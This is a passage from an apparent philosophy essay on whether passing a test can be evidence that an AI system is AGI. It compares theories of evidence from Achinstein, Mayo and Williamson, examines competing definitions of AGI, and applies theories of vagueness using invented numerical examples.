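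The invented AGI test can have the same structure. Suppose, as before, that a quarter of the systems that are not AGI are skilled test-takers, which pass 90% of the time. A pass raises the probability of AGI to 26%, but it also raises the probability that the system is a skilled test-taker from 22.5% to 55.5%. AGI corresponds to Bill, and the skilled test-taker to John. On Achinstein's principles, the pass could be evidence that the system is good at tests without being AGI, in which case it could not also be evidence of AGI.

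Achinstein distinguishes several concepts of evidence. The most demanding is veridical evidence, which he thinks scientists are really after. Newman (2012), in *Thinking about Achinstein’s philosophy of science*, lists its four conditions:

1. Given the observation and the background information, the probability that the hypothesis and the observation have an explanatory connection is more than one half.
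2. The observation, the background information and the hypothesis are all true.
3. The observation does not logically entail the hypothesis.
4. There really is an explanatory connection: one explains the other, or something else explains both.

Potential evidence requires a true observation and correct reasoning from it to the hypothesis, but the hypothesis may be false. Newman explains how this differs from veridical evidence with Achinstein's case of Sam, a patient with spots on his belly. On Monday, his doctor takes the spots as evidence of measles. On Friday, tests show that Sam has a rare virus, which produces the same spots in 1% of cases. The spots were potential evidence of measles because they usually indicate it, but they were never veridical evidence because Sam did not have it.

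A single pass on the invented test is not even potential evidence of AGI. General intelligence can explain a pass only if the system has it, and the probability that it does is just 26%. After three independent passes that probability would be 78%, so the passes could be potential evidence, provided that general intelligence would explain them. They would be veridical evidence only if the system was AGI.

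The explanatory condition can rule out evidence even when the hypothesis is true. If a system is AGI but passes a test only because it saw the answers during training, its general intelligence does not explain the pass, so the pass is not veridical evidence that it is AGI. This fits the complaint of the forum sceptic who wanted to know how a system had solved the puzzles, not just whether it had.

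Achinstein defends a concept of evidence that requires the hypothesis to be true by comparing evidence to a sign or symptom, which points to a fact about the world whether or not anybody notices. He argues that Sam's doctor wanted spots that really came from measles, and would not have been satisfied with spots of a kind that usually comes from measles. Similarly, when J. J. Thomson set out to show that cathode rays carry a negative charge, he wanted his experiments to establish something true.

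Other philosophers in the book that Newman reviews find this unhelpful. Philip Kitcher accepts that scientists want veridical evidence, but he thinks telling them to look for it is like telling them to believe the truth without telling them how to recognise it. Achinstein replies that he is only saying what "evidence" means, and that working out when we have it is a separate task. Newman thinks Achinstein may have described what scientists would like to have, which is not necessarily the concept they need while they are investigating.

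Kitcher's worry is especially serious for AGI, because there is no agreed counterpart to Sam's second test. If people cannot tell whether a system is AGI, they cannot tell whether they have veridical evidence that it is.

### What the spots meant

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, also uses measles as an example, to illustrate one sense of the word "mean". He observed that nobody can sensibly say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles." When spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Grice called this natural meaning. He contrasted it with a conductor who rings a bus's bell three times to signal that the bus is full. We can say that the rings mean the bus is full and add that it isn't, because the conductor has made a mistake.

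In the natural sense of "means", "the pass means that the system is AGI" is false if the system is not AGI, however impressive the test. Likewise, a doctor who learns about Sam's virus should conclude that the spots did not mean measles. If evidence worked like natural meaning, there could be no evidence for a false hypothesis.

But Grice was writing about "mean", and his own method suggests that "evidence" behaves differently. "There was evidence that he had measles, but he didn't have it" is an ordinary sentence, and lawyers say similar things about innocent clients. The corresponding sentence with "meant" sounds like a contradiction. So it would take a separate argument, such as Achinstein's, to show that misleading evidence is not really evidence.

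The bus bell may be the better comparison for some claims about AI. If the organisers of a contest announced that any system scoring above 90% would count as AGI, a score of 91% would mean AGI in roughly the way that three rings mean the bus is full. The score would be a signal under their rule, and could be wrong if they had chosen a bad test. Someone who hears that a score "means AGI" should ask which kind of meaning the speaker intends.

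### Tests that a false hypothesis would probably fail

Deborah Mayo's objection to weak evidence is based on her account of testing, not on ordinary language. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and there is a high probability that it would not have passed the test so well if it were false. This probability is the severity of the test. If the hypothesis would easily have passed even if it were false, passing does not support it.

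On the invented test, a system that is not AGI fails 70% of the time. If a system passes, the claim that it is AGI has therefore been tested with a severity of 70%. Mayo's requirement is a matter of degree, with no exact threshold for evidence. But many researchers try to keep their false positive rate to 5%, and on this test it is 30%. A severe tester would regard the pass as poor evidence at best.

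The same test is much better at showing that a system is not AGI. If the system fails, the claim "not AGI" has survived the test. If that claim were false, the system would pass 95% of the time, so the severity is 95%.

Severity is different from probability. Suppose someone gives a system a 1% chance of being AGI, and it then passes a harder test, which an AGI would pass 95% of the time and any other system 5% of the time. The severity is 95%, but the probability of AGI rises only to 16%. A severe tester can call this good evidence, while someone who asks for absolute support cannot. Conversely, a person who starts at 60% will be 83% sure of AGI after a pass on the original test, although the severity is still 70%.

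Mayo also warns against comparing a hypothesis with only one rival. Seeing one white swan is infinitely more probable if 90% of swans are white than if all of them are black. But it does very little to show that the figure is 90%, because it does not rule out 30% or 50%. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that a system is generally intelligent because it solved puzzles that a crude search program could not have solved. The system might only be a skilled test-taker. If skilled test-takers pass the invented test 90% of the time, the test has only a 10% chance of exposing one, which is not apparent from its overall severity of 70%.

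Mayo mainly criticises the Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio used as a test. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a system that is not AGI and announces only the best result. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 97%, so the announced pass has a severity of only 3%. Someone who hears only about this pass will still calculate a likelihood ratio of 3.17 in favour of AGI.

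A Bayesian who knows about the other attempts has a good answer to this. The public has learned only that at least one of ten versions passed. That is almost certain if the versions are AGI and 97% likely if they are not, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.03. When the selective reporting is known about, both methods show that the announcement is nearly worthless as evidence.

The disagreement remains even when a tester publishes everything. Suppose one tester planned to run exactly six tests, another kept testing until the results looked good and stopped after six, and both got the same six results. Most Bayesians say the two should draw the same conclusion because the likelihoods are the same. Mayo disagrees because the second tester's plan made a false alarm more likely. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who defend Bayes factors, accept that their assessment of the data does not depend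 on how severe the test was, and they propose a Bayesian definition of severity instead. Mayo replies that people can redefine the word, but that this will not give researchers the protection they need against false findings.

Bayesians can reply that strong misleading evidence is rare under any stopping rule. But that guarantee depends on known pass rates and a hypothesis fixed in advance, and testers of AI systems often have neither. Mayo's demand to know how the result came about is therefore reasonable even if one rejects her theory of evidence.

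A false hypothesis can still pass a severe test. If only 3% of systems that are not AGI could pass the invented test, a pass would have a severity of 97%, but 27 of the 900 systems that are not AGI would still pass. The severe tester must say that there is good evidence that each of these 27 is AGI, even though none of them is.

### Evidence as what one knows

Timothy Williamson's theory that a person's evidence is whatever that person knows does not require the hypothesis being supported to be true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson starts from the idea that evidence is what hypotheses explain. A hypothesis can explain that a knife is bloody, but not the knife itself, so evidence consists of propositions, such as that the knife is bloody or that the system passed.

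Williamson's theory counts only what people know as evidence, and nobody can know something false, so evidence is always true. If a clerk records a fail as a pass, "the system passed" is not evidence of anything, even if everybody thinks it is. But if the system did pass and people know it, that fact is part of their evidence whether or not the system is AGI. So the hypothesis it supports can still be false. A Bayesian can accept this theory and add that a known fact is evidence for any hypothesis it makes more probable.

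For one pass on the invented test, the verdicts are as follows:

| What evidence requires | Is the pass evidence of AGI? | Was it, once we learn the system is not AGI? | Can a false hypothesis have evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise in probability | Yes, from 10% to 26% | Yes | Yes |
| A probability above one half | No | No | Yes |
| Potential evidence (Achinstein) | No | No | Yes |
| Veridical evidence (Achinstein) | No | No | No |
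| Natural meaning (Grice) | Only if the system is AGI | No | No |
| A severe test (Mayo) | Poor evidence at best | Poor evidence at best | Yes |
| Knowledge that raises the probability | Yes, if we know it passed | Yes | Yes |

So most people who deny that the pass is evidence of AGI do so because the support is too weak. They would have to accept a stronger result as evidence even if the system turned out not to be AGI. Only veridical evidence and natural meaning require the hypothesis to be true.

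The Bayesian's "yes" in the third column means that the pass was evidence relative to what people knew before they learned that the system is not AGI. Once they know that for certain, the pass cannot make it any more probable for them that the system is AGI. We usually talk about evidence in this backward-looking way too, as when we discuss an old murder case in which the knife pointed to the wrong man.

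### Bayesian replies

Carnap, and later the philosopher Wesley Salmon, answered examples like the lottery by distinguishing two senses of "evidence". In the incremental sense, the destruction of the tickets is evidence that Bill won, because it raises the probability that he did. It is not evidence in the absolute sense, which requires the probability to be high. Achinstein replies that we can talk about increases in salary without supposing that "salary" has a special sense in which it means an increase. Logins agrees, and adds that "evidence" does not behave like a word with two meanings, such as "bank". They seem to be right that the word has only one meaning, but raising a probability is still different from making it high.

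Patrick Maher instead uses Grice's point about conversation to argue that the swimmer's getting into the pool is evidence that she will drown, but too little to be worth mentioning. Achinstein answers that getting into an elevator raises his risk of being injured in an elevator accident from zero to 1 in 6 million. He thinks it is wrong to call this evidence that he will be injured, and that the reason is the low resulting probability rather than the small increase.

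The lottery example supports Achinstein on this point. A nearly tenfold rise in Bill's chances is well worth mentioning, but it still sounds wrong to call it evidence that he won. So on the ordinary use of "evidence that", the objectors on the forum had a better case than the commenter allowed.

However, the high bar leaves no convenient word for a fact that matters a little. Kenna's *In Defense of Positive Relevance* (2011) defends the Bayesian definition, which sorts facts into evidence for a hypothesis, evidence against it and neutral facts. With a higher bar, passing a test that triples the odds of AGI is evidence neither for AGI nor against it, so it is grouped with facts that are irrelevant to the question.

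Logins proposes a compromise. Achinstein may be right that the destruction of the tickets is not evidence that Bill won, but the hypothesis that Bill won is still better supported than it was before. Logins thinks Achinstein would have to reject even this, because a hypothesis that is more supported than it was must be supported, and a hypothesis is supported only if its probability exceeds some threshold. Bill's chance of 1 in 101 does not exceed it, so the hypothesis that he won is not supported, and therefore is not more supported than it was.

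Logins attacks the first step. A five-year-old can be taller than a three-year-old without being tall. Achinstein could object that "supported" is unlike "tall". Logins agrees, but thinks it behaves more like "pure", since we say "completely supported" but not "slightly supported". One sample of water can also be purer than another without being pure. Logins acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because "slight support" sounds fine. But it still shows that "more supported" need not imply "supported".

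This compromise gives both sides on the forum most of what they wanted. Passing one test gives the claim that the system is AGI more support than it had, but not enough to make it well supported. The commenter could have made the whole argument about chess and puzzles in these terms.

### Arguing without the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers offers a way to find out how much of the dispute would then be left. He begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and a group of people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree about how the man and the squirrel move and disagree only about what "go round" means. Once they notice this, they have nothing left to argue about.

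Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and any obvious synonyms. The parties then try to state, without those words, something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about the world. Otherwise it was probably about the word, unless the word is so basic that the disagreement cannot be put any other way.

Suppose, then, that a Bayesian and someone who thinks evidence requires absolute support both know the numbers for the invented test, but are not allowed to use the words "evidence", "support", "confirm" or "sign". They agree that a pass makes AGI more probable than it was, but still less likely than not, because 74% of the systems that pass are not AGI. They also agree that it would be a mistake to believe, on the strength of this pass, that the system is AGI. Their disagreement about whether the pass is evidence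 disappears once the words are removed.

Achinstein might reply that the destruction of the other tickets gives him no confidence at all that Bill won, whereas a Bayesian would say that it gives a little. If the prize is $10,000, the destruction raises the fair price of Bill's ticket from $10 to $99. If Achinstein would then pay more for the ticket, as he should, he and the Bayesian disagree only about whether to call the change an increase in confidence.

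The title question is verbal in the same way when a believer in veridical evidence and a Bayesian disagree about it. Both can accept that the system passed, that this made AGI more probable given what people knew, and that the system is not AGI. Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered versions of it. The pass is then evidence-1, because it raised the probability, but not evidence-2, because the hypothesis is false. Evidence-1 is useful to someone who does not yet know what the system is, while evidence-2 is useful afterwards for identifying which earlier results had pointed to the truth.

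But several disagreements remain after the ban. Achinstein's explanatory condition becomes the question of whether the system passed because of abilities that would carry over to other tasks, which is a question about the machine. Mayo and the Bayesians still disagree about whether two testers with identical results should reach the same conclusion if they had different plans for when to stop testing, and about whether it makes sense to give "this system is AGI" a probability before testing it. The forum participants would still argue about how many narrow systems could solve the puzzles.

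People can also still disagree about how probable it must be that a system is AGI before someone may simply state that it is. One person may accept 80% and another may want 99%, even if they agree on how probable it is and on the definitions. The answer depends partly on how much harm a false statement would do and partly on whether listeners can check it for themselves.

The objectors on the forum worried about a weaker statement, "there is evidence that this system is AGI". Whether to use that sentence is a dispute about the word "evidence", but it may still be worth having. Chalmers notes that it can matter a lot whether people call something torture or terrorism, because the word affects what others do. Similarly, if a company says it has evidence that its system is AGI when the result leaves the probability at 26%, many listeners may conclude that the system is probably AGI.

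A researcher could test whether the sentence "there is evidence that this system is AGI" misleads the public. The researcher could tell one group only that there is such evidence, tell another that the system passed a test which 30% of ordinary systems also pass, and ask both how likely the system is to be AGI. If the first group gives a much higher figure than the test result justifies, the objectors are right that the sentence misleads the public, even if every Bayesian would accept it as true. The same sentence would do little harm among engineers who will ask how often ordinary systems pass.

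## The view that AGI is too ill defined for evidence to settle

The invented test, in which 100 of the 1,000 systems were AGI and 900 were not, assumes that every system either is AGI or is not. Some of the people building these systems seem to doubt that. Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the same briefing that he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term", as Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes. If they are right, it is unclear what the evidence is supposed to show.

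### One system, two verdicts

Suppose two engineers, Ada and Ben, know everything a system can do, how reliably and at what cost. It does most office work better than most professionals, but it needs far more practice than a person does to learn anything new, and it loses what it has learned by the next day. Ada calls the system AGI because it can do so much, and Ben refuses to because it learns so badly. Another test could not settle the matter, because they already know what the result would be. If they followed Chalmers's method and stopped using "AGI" and its synonyms, they would have nothing left to disagree about regarding the system.

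*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

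*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines these ten GPT-5 scores in other ways, without testing the model again. The scores average 58% in that paper. Their geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is 16%. Fourati prefers to average over a range of methods, from lenient to very strict, which gives 24%.

Fourati chose a strict method on the grounds that a system that cannot remember or reason is not general, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, concede that other weightings could be reasonable, and recommend publishing the whole profile. But the stricter methods involve arbitrary choices too. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with one thousandth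 would have given a score of 31% instead of 16%.

The choice of method also affects how much an improvement seems to matter. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30% and nothing else changed, the plain average would go up by 3 percentage points and the geometric mean by about 40.

Still, two people can agree on all the facts about a system while one of them is wrong about what the word for it means. Anyone who called Deep Blue an AGI would have misunderstood the term, however much they knew about chess computers. The argument about Ada and Ben therefore needs the further premise that both of them use "AGI" legitimately.

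Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, would reject that premise. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, he says the term has long had a reasonably clear meaning, which is an intelligence that is flexible and general, and about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He says that Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term, approved this wording in 2023. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, adds that recent claims of AGI depend on redefining it. If they are right, Ada has got the meaning wrong.

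But asking the term's inventors does not settle the matter. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the physicist who invented the term thought AGI was already here. The wording that Goertzel and Legg approved also does not specify how close to human reliability a system must come. It probably rules out some uses of the word, such as calling a very profitable chess program AGI, but it is too imprecise to decide between Ada and Ben.

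### What the main definitions measure

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists more than a dozen tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed, and finds that none is generally accepted. Four definitions come up most often, and a system could do well by one and badly by another.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a set of AGI levels in November 2023. The levels separate how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers, since a pocket calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but can't do other tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that the researchers put leading language models at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". They reserved "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people mean by AGI, for systems that can match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks,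 and they thought no public system had reached it.

DeepMind's own chief executive, Demis Hassabis, uses a much more demanding definition. He told an interviewer in January 2026 that an AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", as quoted by Marcus (2026) in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. It should be able to come up with something like general relativity, invent a new genre of art as Picasso did, and control a body as well as an athlete. Hassabis thought that the systems of the time were "nowhere near" this. No individual human meets this definition, because it compares a machine with the best of humanity rather than with a competent professional, as the levels do.

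Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily skills and specialised professional knowledge because they want to measure a mind rather than its usefulness to an employer. Their standard is stricter than it sounds, since a score of 100% requires mastery of all ten abilities, which they say is more than a college degree would imply. The project's website still lists only GPT-4, at 27%, and GPT-5, so their latest assessment dates from October 2025.

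François Chollet's definition, which ARC Prize uses, depends on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Two programs that play a game equally well are equal at that game on DeepMind's levels of AGI, but for Chollet the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. In the latest verdict under this definition, on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize declined to claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Astra had needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels in the newest puzzles, but ARC Prize noted that these puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

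OpenAI's charter definition, quoted earlier, combines autonomy with economically valuable work. Marcus objects that a company could meet the economic part by building a separate narrow program for every job, without any of the programs being general. There is also no clear verdict on whether Astra meets the definition. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI thinks Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, while Business Standard notes that the company made no formal claim in its launch materials. OpenAI's own test, GDPval, covers valuable tasks from 44 occupations, but the company published no GDPval score for Astra at the launch, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). Even a high score would not have shown that Astra meets the definition, because the test consists of one-off tasks, not whole jobs held over months.

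| Definition | What it measures | Latest verdict | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's levels | Performance and breadth, against skilled adults | Leading language models are "Emerging", not yet "Competent" | November 2023 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mastery of ten human mental abilities | GPT-5 scores 57% | October 2025 |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Efficiency at learning new skills | No claim that Astra is AGI | September 2026 |
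| OpenAI's charter | Autonomy and most economically valuable work | No formal verdict; Brockman personally thinks AGI is here | September 2026 |

The four verdicts in this table concern different models and span almost three years, during which models improved enormously. DeepMind's researchers might put Astra several levels higher than the models they looked at in 2023. To show that the definitions themselves conflict, someone has to apply them to the same evidence.

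### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones tries to do this. The paper groups definitions into five families by what they count: performance on tasks, economic substitution, position on a scale of levels, a psychological profile, or efficiency of learning. People who hold a sixth position refuse to give any threshold. Aguilera Briones then asks what each family implies about the claim, often made in some form, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

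The claim holds only under the performance family of definitions, and only if the chosen tasks are broad enough. It fails under the psychological profile because the systems had such poor long-term memory, and under the learning-efficiency family because the best entry in a 2025 contest on the ARC puzzles solved only 24%. The systems rate as "Emerging" on DeepMind's levels, and the claim can't be settled under the economic family without evidence that AI can replace most workers.

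The claim gets its force from the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests someone who can remember last week, learn a new job and find their way around a strange town. But the claim requires only that the system beat such a person at a list of tasks, and whoever makes the claim can choose the list. A defender can reply that the stricter definitions require too much, since a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do is general enough. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but points out that it is an argument for choosing one definition over another and adds no facts about the systems.

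The evidence in the comparison comes from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is out of date. Astra got a near-perfect score on a harder set of puzzles, so nobody can now reject the claim just because AI systems fail at ARC. Aguilera Briones also invented the exact wording of the claim, drew up the families and applied them alone, and says that other people would need to repeat the exercise before it counts as validated. The comparison also assumes that a definition is meant to let the public decide whether AGI has arrived. Someone who wanted an early warning of danger might sensibly prefer a looser definition, even though it gives more false alarms.

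*The Relativity of AGI*, by Majumdar (2026), makes the more radical argument that claims of AGI are "not false but undefined" until the speaker specifies several parameters. Majumdar writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is a measure of performance, and B is a budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools.

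Whether a system qualifies as AGI can depend on details that a definition leaves blank, such as the mix of tasks. Suppose that AGI requires an average success rate of 80%, and that a system succeeds at 95% of familiar tasks and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 90% of the tasks are familiar, the system averages 89.5% and qualifies, but if only half are, it averages 67.5% and does not. Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can overturn a verdict. In this example, the system qualifies if 73% of the tasks are familiar but not if 72% are.

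So a claim of AGI can depend heavily on choices that the speaker has not mentioned, but it can still be meaningful when those choices are left unstated. "Everest is tall" is true without a stated comparison, because it is true on any comparison that a listener might reasonably have in mind. Similarly, if a system succeeded at nearly everything under every reasonable mix of tasks and every reasonable budget, nobody would need to specify the mix or the budget. Majumdar's point matters most for systems that count as AGI on some reasonable choices and not on others.

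Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI with complete reliability, using results related to the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This limits proof more than evidence. A tester who draws 1,000 tasks at random and sees a system succeed at 900 of them has very good evidence, though not proof, that its true success rate on that mix is within about two percentage points of 90%.

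### A thousand slightly better systems

Choosing a definition of AGI would not remove all the unclarity. The business professor Ethan Mollick chose one before judging Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as an AI that equals most human experts at most kinds of mental work people do on computers. Mollick judged the model "almost" AGI. The word "most" in his definition has no exact boundary, either for the experts or for the kinds of work.

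Philosophers call words like "AGI" vague. Imagine 1,001 systems, numbered 0 to 1,000. System 0 is a pocket calculator, and system 1,000 can do and learn everything that any human can. Each system can do one small thing that the previous one can't, such as reading a slightly messier receipt. One small thing never seems to make the difference between AGI and not AGI. But if it never does, then since system 0 is not AGI, neither is system 1, nor system 2, and so on up to system 1,000, which is absurd. This is a version of the ancient paradox of the heap, in which no single grain of sand seems to turn a few grains into a heap.

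Timothy Williamson, whose theory of evidence as knowledge came up earlier, argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that a vague word has a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is. On this view, system 612 might not be AGI while system 613 is. The way people use the word fixes the boundary, but too intricately for anyone to trace. Even somebody who guessed correctly that system 612 is not AGI would not know it, because they would have said the same about system 613, which looks just like it, and been wrong.

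Many philosophers find it unbelievable that imprecise use of a word could fix such an exact line. Williamson's main argument is that the alternatives are worse. Someone who says that system 612 neither is AGI nor isn't is saying both that it is not AGI and that it is not the case that it is not AGI, which is a contradiction.

This theory changes almost nothing about evidence. Each system is AGI or it isn't, so the hypothesis that it is AGI has a truth value and Bayes' theorem applies as before. A pass on the invented test is misleading evidence if system 612 is the one that passes, but not if it is system 613, though no one could ever find out which of these had happened.

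In 1975 Kit Fine developed a different theory, in which a vague word has many sharpenings, or acceptable ways of making it precise. One sharpening of "AGI" might draw the line at system 500 and another at system 700. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. "System 600 is AGI" is then neither true nor false. "Somewhere in the series there is a first AGI" is true, because every sharpening has one, even though no system is the first on every sharpening. Critics find this result hard to accept. They also ask where the acceptable sharpenings stop, since that boundary looks vague too.

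If system 600 passes the invented test, then under Fine's theory there is no answer to whether the result is misleading. Evidence is misleading when it favours a false hypothesis, and "system 600 is AGI" is neither true nor false. Knowing everything about the system and the test would not settle the question.

A third group of philosophers holds that truth comes in degrees. "This system is AGI" might be true to degree 0 for the calculator, 0.6 for system 600 and 1 for system 1,000. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Brockman talking a little like this to an interviewer earlier in 2026, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there." The usual objection is that degrees combine strangely. Under the most common rule, "system 600 is AGI or it is not" is true only to degree 0.6, the degree of its truer half, although it sounds like a logical truth.

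Nicholas Smith, who defends degrees of truth, has proposed that a person's credence, or degree of confidence, in a statement should equal its expected truth value, which is the average of its possible degrees of truth weighted by their probabilities. If Ada is certain that a system is number 600, her credence that it is AGI should be 0.6. If Ben thinks it equally likely to be number 200 or number 1,000, his credence should also be 0.6, which is half of 0.2 plus half of 1.

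Ada and Ben now have the same credence for different reasons. Ben doesn't know one of the facts, and a good test would move his credence to 0.2 or to 1. Ada knows all the facts, so no test could change hers. When someone says they are "60% sure" that a system is AGI, listeners should therefore ask which results, if any, would change that figure.

On this theory, a result could count as misleading if it moves someone's credence away from the degree to which the statement is true. For system 600, that degree is 0.6. A pass that raises a person's credence from 0.10 to 0.26 moves it towards 0.6, so it does not mislead them, but a result that raised it from 0.6 to 0.95 would. The same system could produce both results, so "there is evidence that it is AGI when it is not" is too crude a description of either.

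### How much is evidence and how much is choice

In practice, people are unsure both about what a system can do and about which definition to use. It is possible to keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Suppose that Ada and Ben no longer have a complete profile, and that they consider three definitions. They share the same credences that a new system meets each one. The system then learns a set of unfamiliar games in only a few attempts, and they update. The numbers are invented:

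| Definition | Credence before | Credence after | Ada's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does most tasks well | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| Masters all ten abilities | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| Learns as efficiently as people | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 0.6 |

The weights express how much each definition counts for that person. Ada treats the three equally, while Ben cares mostly about learning. Each of them multiplies the credences by the weights and adds up:

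Ada: (0.90 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.50 before, and (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.62 after

Ben: 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.33 before, and 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.52 after

Ada and Ben agree on the credences, which changed with evidence about the system. They chose the weights themselves, and the games gave them no basis for that choice. Ben's total rises more than Ada's, by 0.19 compared with 0.12, because the result bears mainly on the definition he cares about.

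Suppose next that Ada and Ben learn everything about the system and find that it meets only the first definition. Ada's total is then 0.33 and Ben's is 0.10. The remaining difference comes entirely from the weights, which express their original dispute as numbers. If the system had met all three definitions, both totals would have been 1 regardless of the weights.

But the games were evidence even before anyone settled the weights. None of the three credences fell, so the total rises for everyone except a person who gives all the weight to the second definition, for whom it stays the same. People who disagree about what AGI is can therefore agree that a result is evidence that a system is AGI. This fails only when a result raises some credences and lowers others. If a system mastered accountancy after practising on a billion sets of accounts, that might raise the credence that it does most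 tasks well and lower the credence that it learns as efficiently as people. Ada could then reasonably count the result as evidence for AGI, and Ben could count it as evidence against.

Separating the two parts also makes it easier to notice when someone changes their standard after seeing the evidence. Suppose Ada saw the result and then switched to Ben's weights. Her total would go from 0.50 to 0.52, and she might say that the games had hardly changed her mind. But the evidence raised her total by 0.12, and the new weights cancelled most of that rise. She may have had a good reason to change the weights, but it was not something she learned about the system.

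The meaning of the totals depends on the theory of vagueness. Williamson holds that "AGI" has one exact correct meaning. If it is one of these three definitions, the weights can be Ada's credences about which one it is, and her 0.62 is an ordinary probability. On Smith's theory, the weights can be the degrees to which meeting each definition would make "it is AGI" true, and 0.62 is then the expected truth value. A follower of Fine would give a range instead of the total. The credence that the system is AGI on all three definitions cannot be above the lowest of the three figures, so it was at most 0.20 before the games and is at most 0.40 after them. The credence that it is AGI on at least one definition was at least 0.90 and is now at least 0.95.

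Evidence can sometimes help set the weights. If Ada only wants to know what most English speakers mean by "AGI", a survey could give her evidence about the word. If she is drafting a rule or a contract, she has to ask what the word is for, and two people with different purposes may have no reason to agree on the weights.

### Clear cases

"Bald" is vague too, yet people accept that there can be evidence about whether a man is bald. A comb full of hair in his bathroom is such evidence, even to someone who has never met him. The existence of borderline cases doesn't make it unclear whether a man with no hair is bald, or whether a man with a full head of hair is. Likewise, the pocket calculator is not AGI on any definition, and system 1,000 is AGI on all of them.

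For some systems, the title question can be answered without settling what AGI is. Suppose a company shows a film of its new system doing the work of a lawyer, a plumber's dispatcher and a physics student, and learning each job in an afternoon. Later it emerges that people in a back room were typing the answers, and that the system itself can do little more than greet customers. Under every definition in the debate, the film made it more probable that the system was AGI, but the system didn't meet any of those definitions. Anyone who thinks evidence can be misleading should accept this as an example.

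Baldness depends on little more than how much hair a man has and where, so people who disagree about whether he is bald still agree on what would make him balder. AGI, however, depends on many abilities, and people disagree about which of them matter. Ada and Ben can therefore disagree about whether a system with wide knowledge is closer to AGI than one that learns quickly. "Athletic" may be a better comparison than "bald". People can disagree about whether a weightlifter who can't run is more athletic than a runner who can't lift, but a decathlon champion is clearly athletic and a bedridden patient clearly is not.

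The view that AGI is too ill defined for evidence to settle is right only about systems that meet some reasonable definitions of AGI but not others. These are the systems people argue about most, though evidence can still settle which definitions they meet.

### Whether the disagreement is itself evidence

Someone might try to avoid the problem by arguing that AGI's arrival would be obvious to everyone, so it must not have arrived yet, because people still disagree about it.

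Continued arguments about whether AGI has arrived are evidence against its arrival only if they would be less likely had it arrived. Suppose a person starts at 50%, and there is a 90% chance that people would still be arguing if AGI had not arrived. By Hassabis's definition, an AGI could produce new physics and new kinds of art, and the chance that people would still argue about such a system might be only 5%. The continued arguments then lower the person's probability from 50% to about 5%. Other people use much looser definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says "We got AGI when we started to have language", in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. If AGI means that, people with stricter definitions would dispute its arrival anyway, so the chance of continued arguments is about 90% whether or not it has arrived, and the arguments are not evidence either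 way.

The argument is therefore strong only for demanding definitions of AGI, which few people think any system meets anyway. It is weak against someone like Agüera y Arcas, who uses a less demanding definition.

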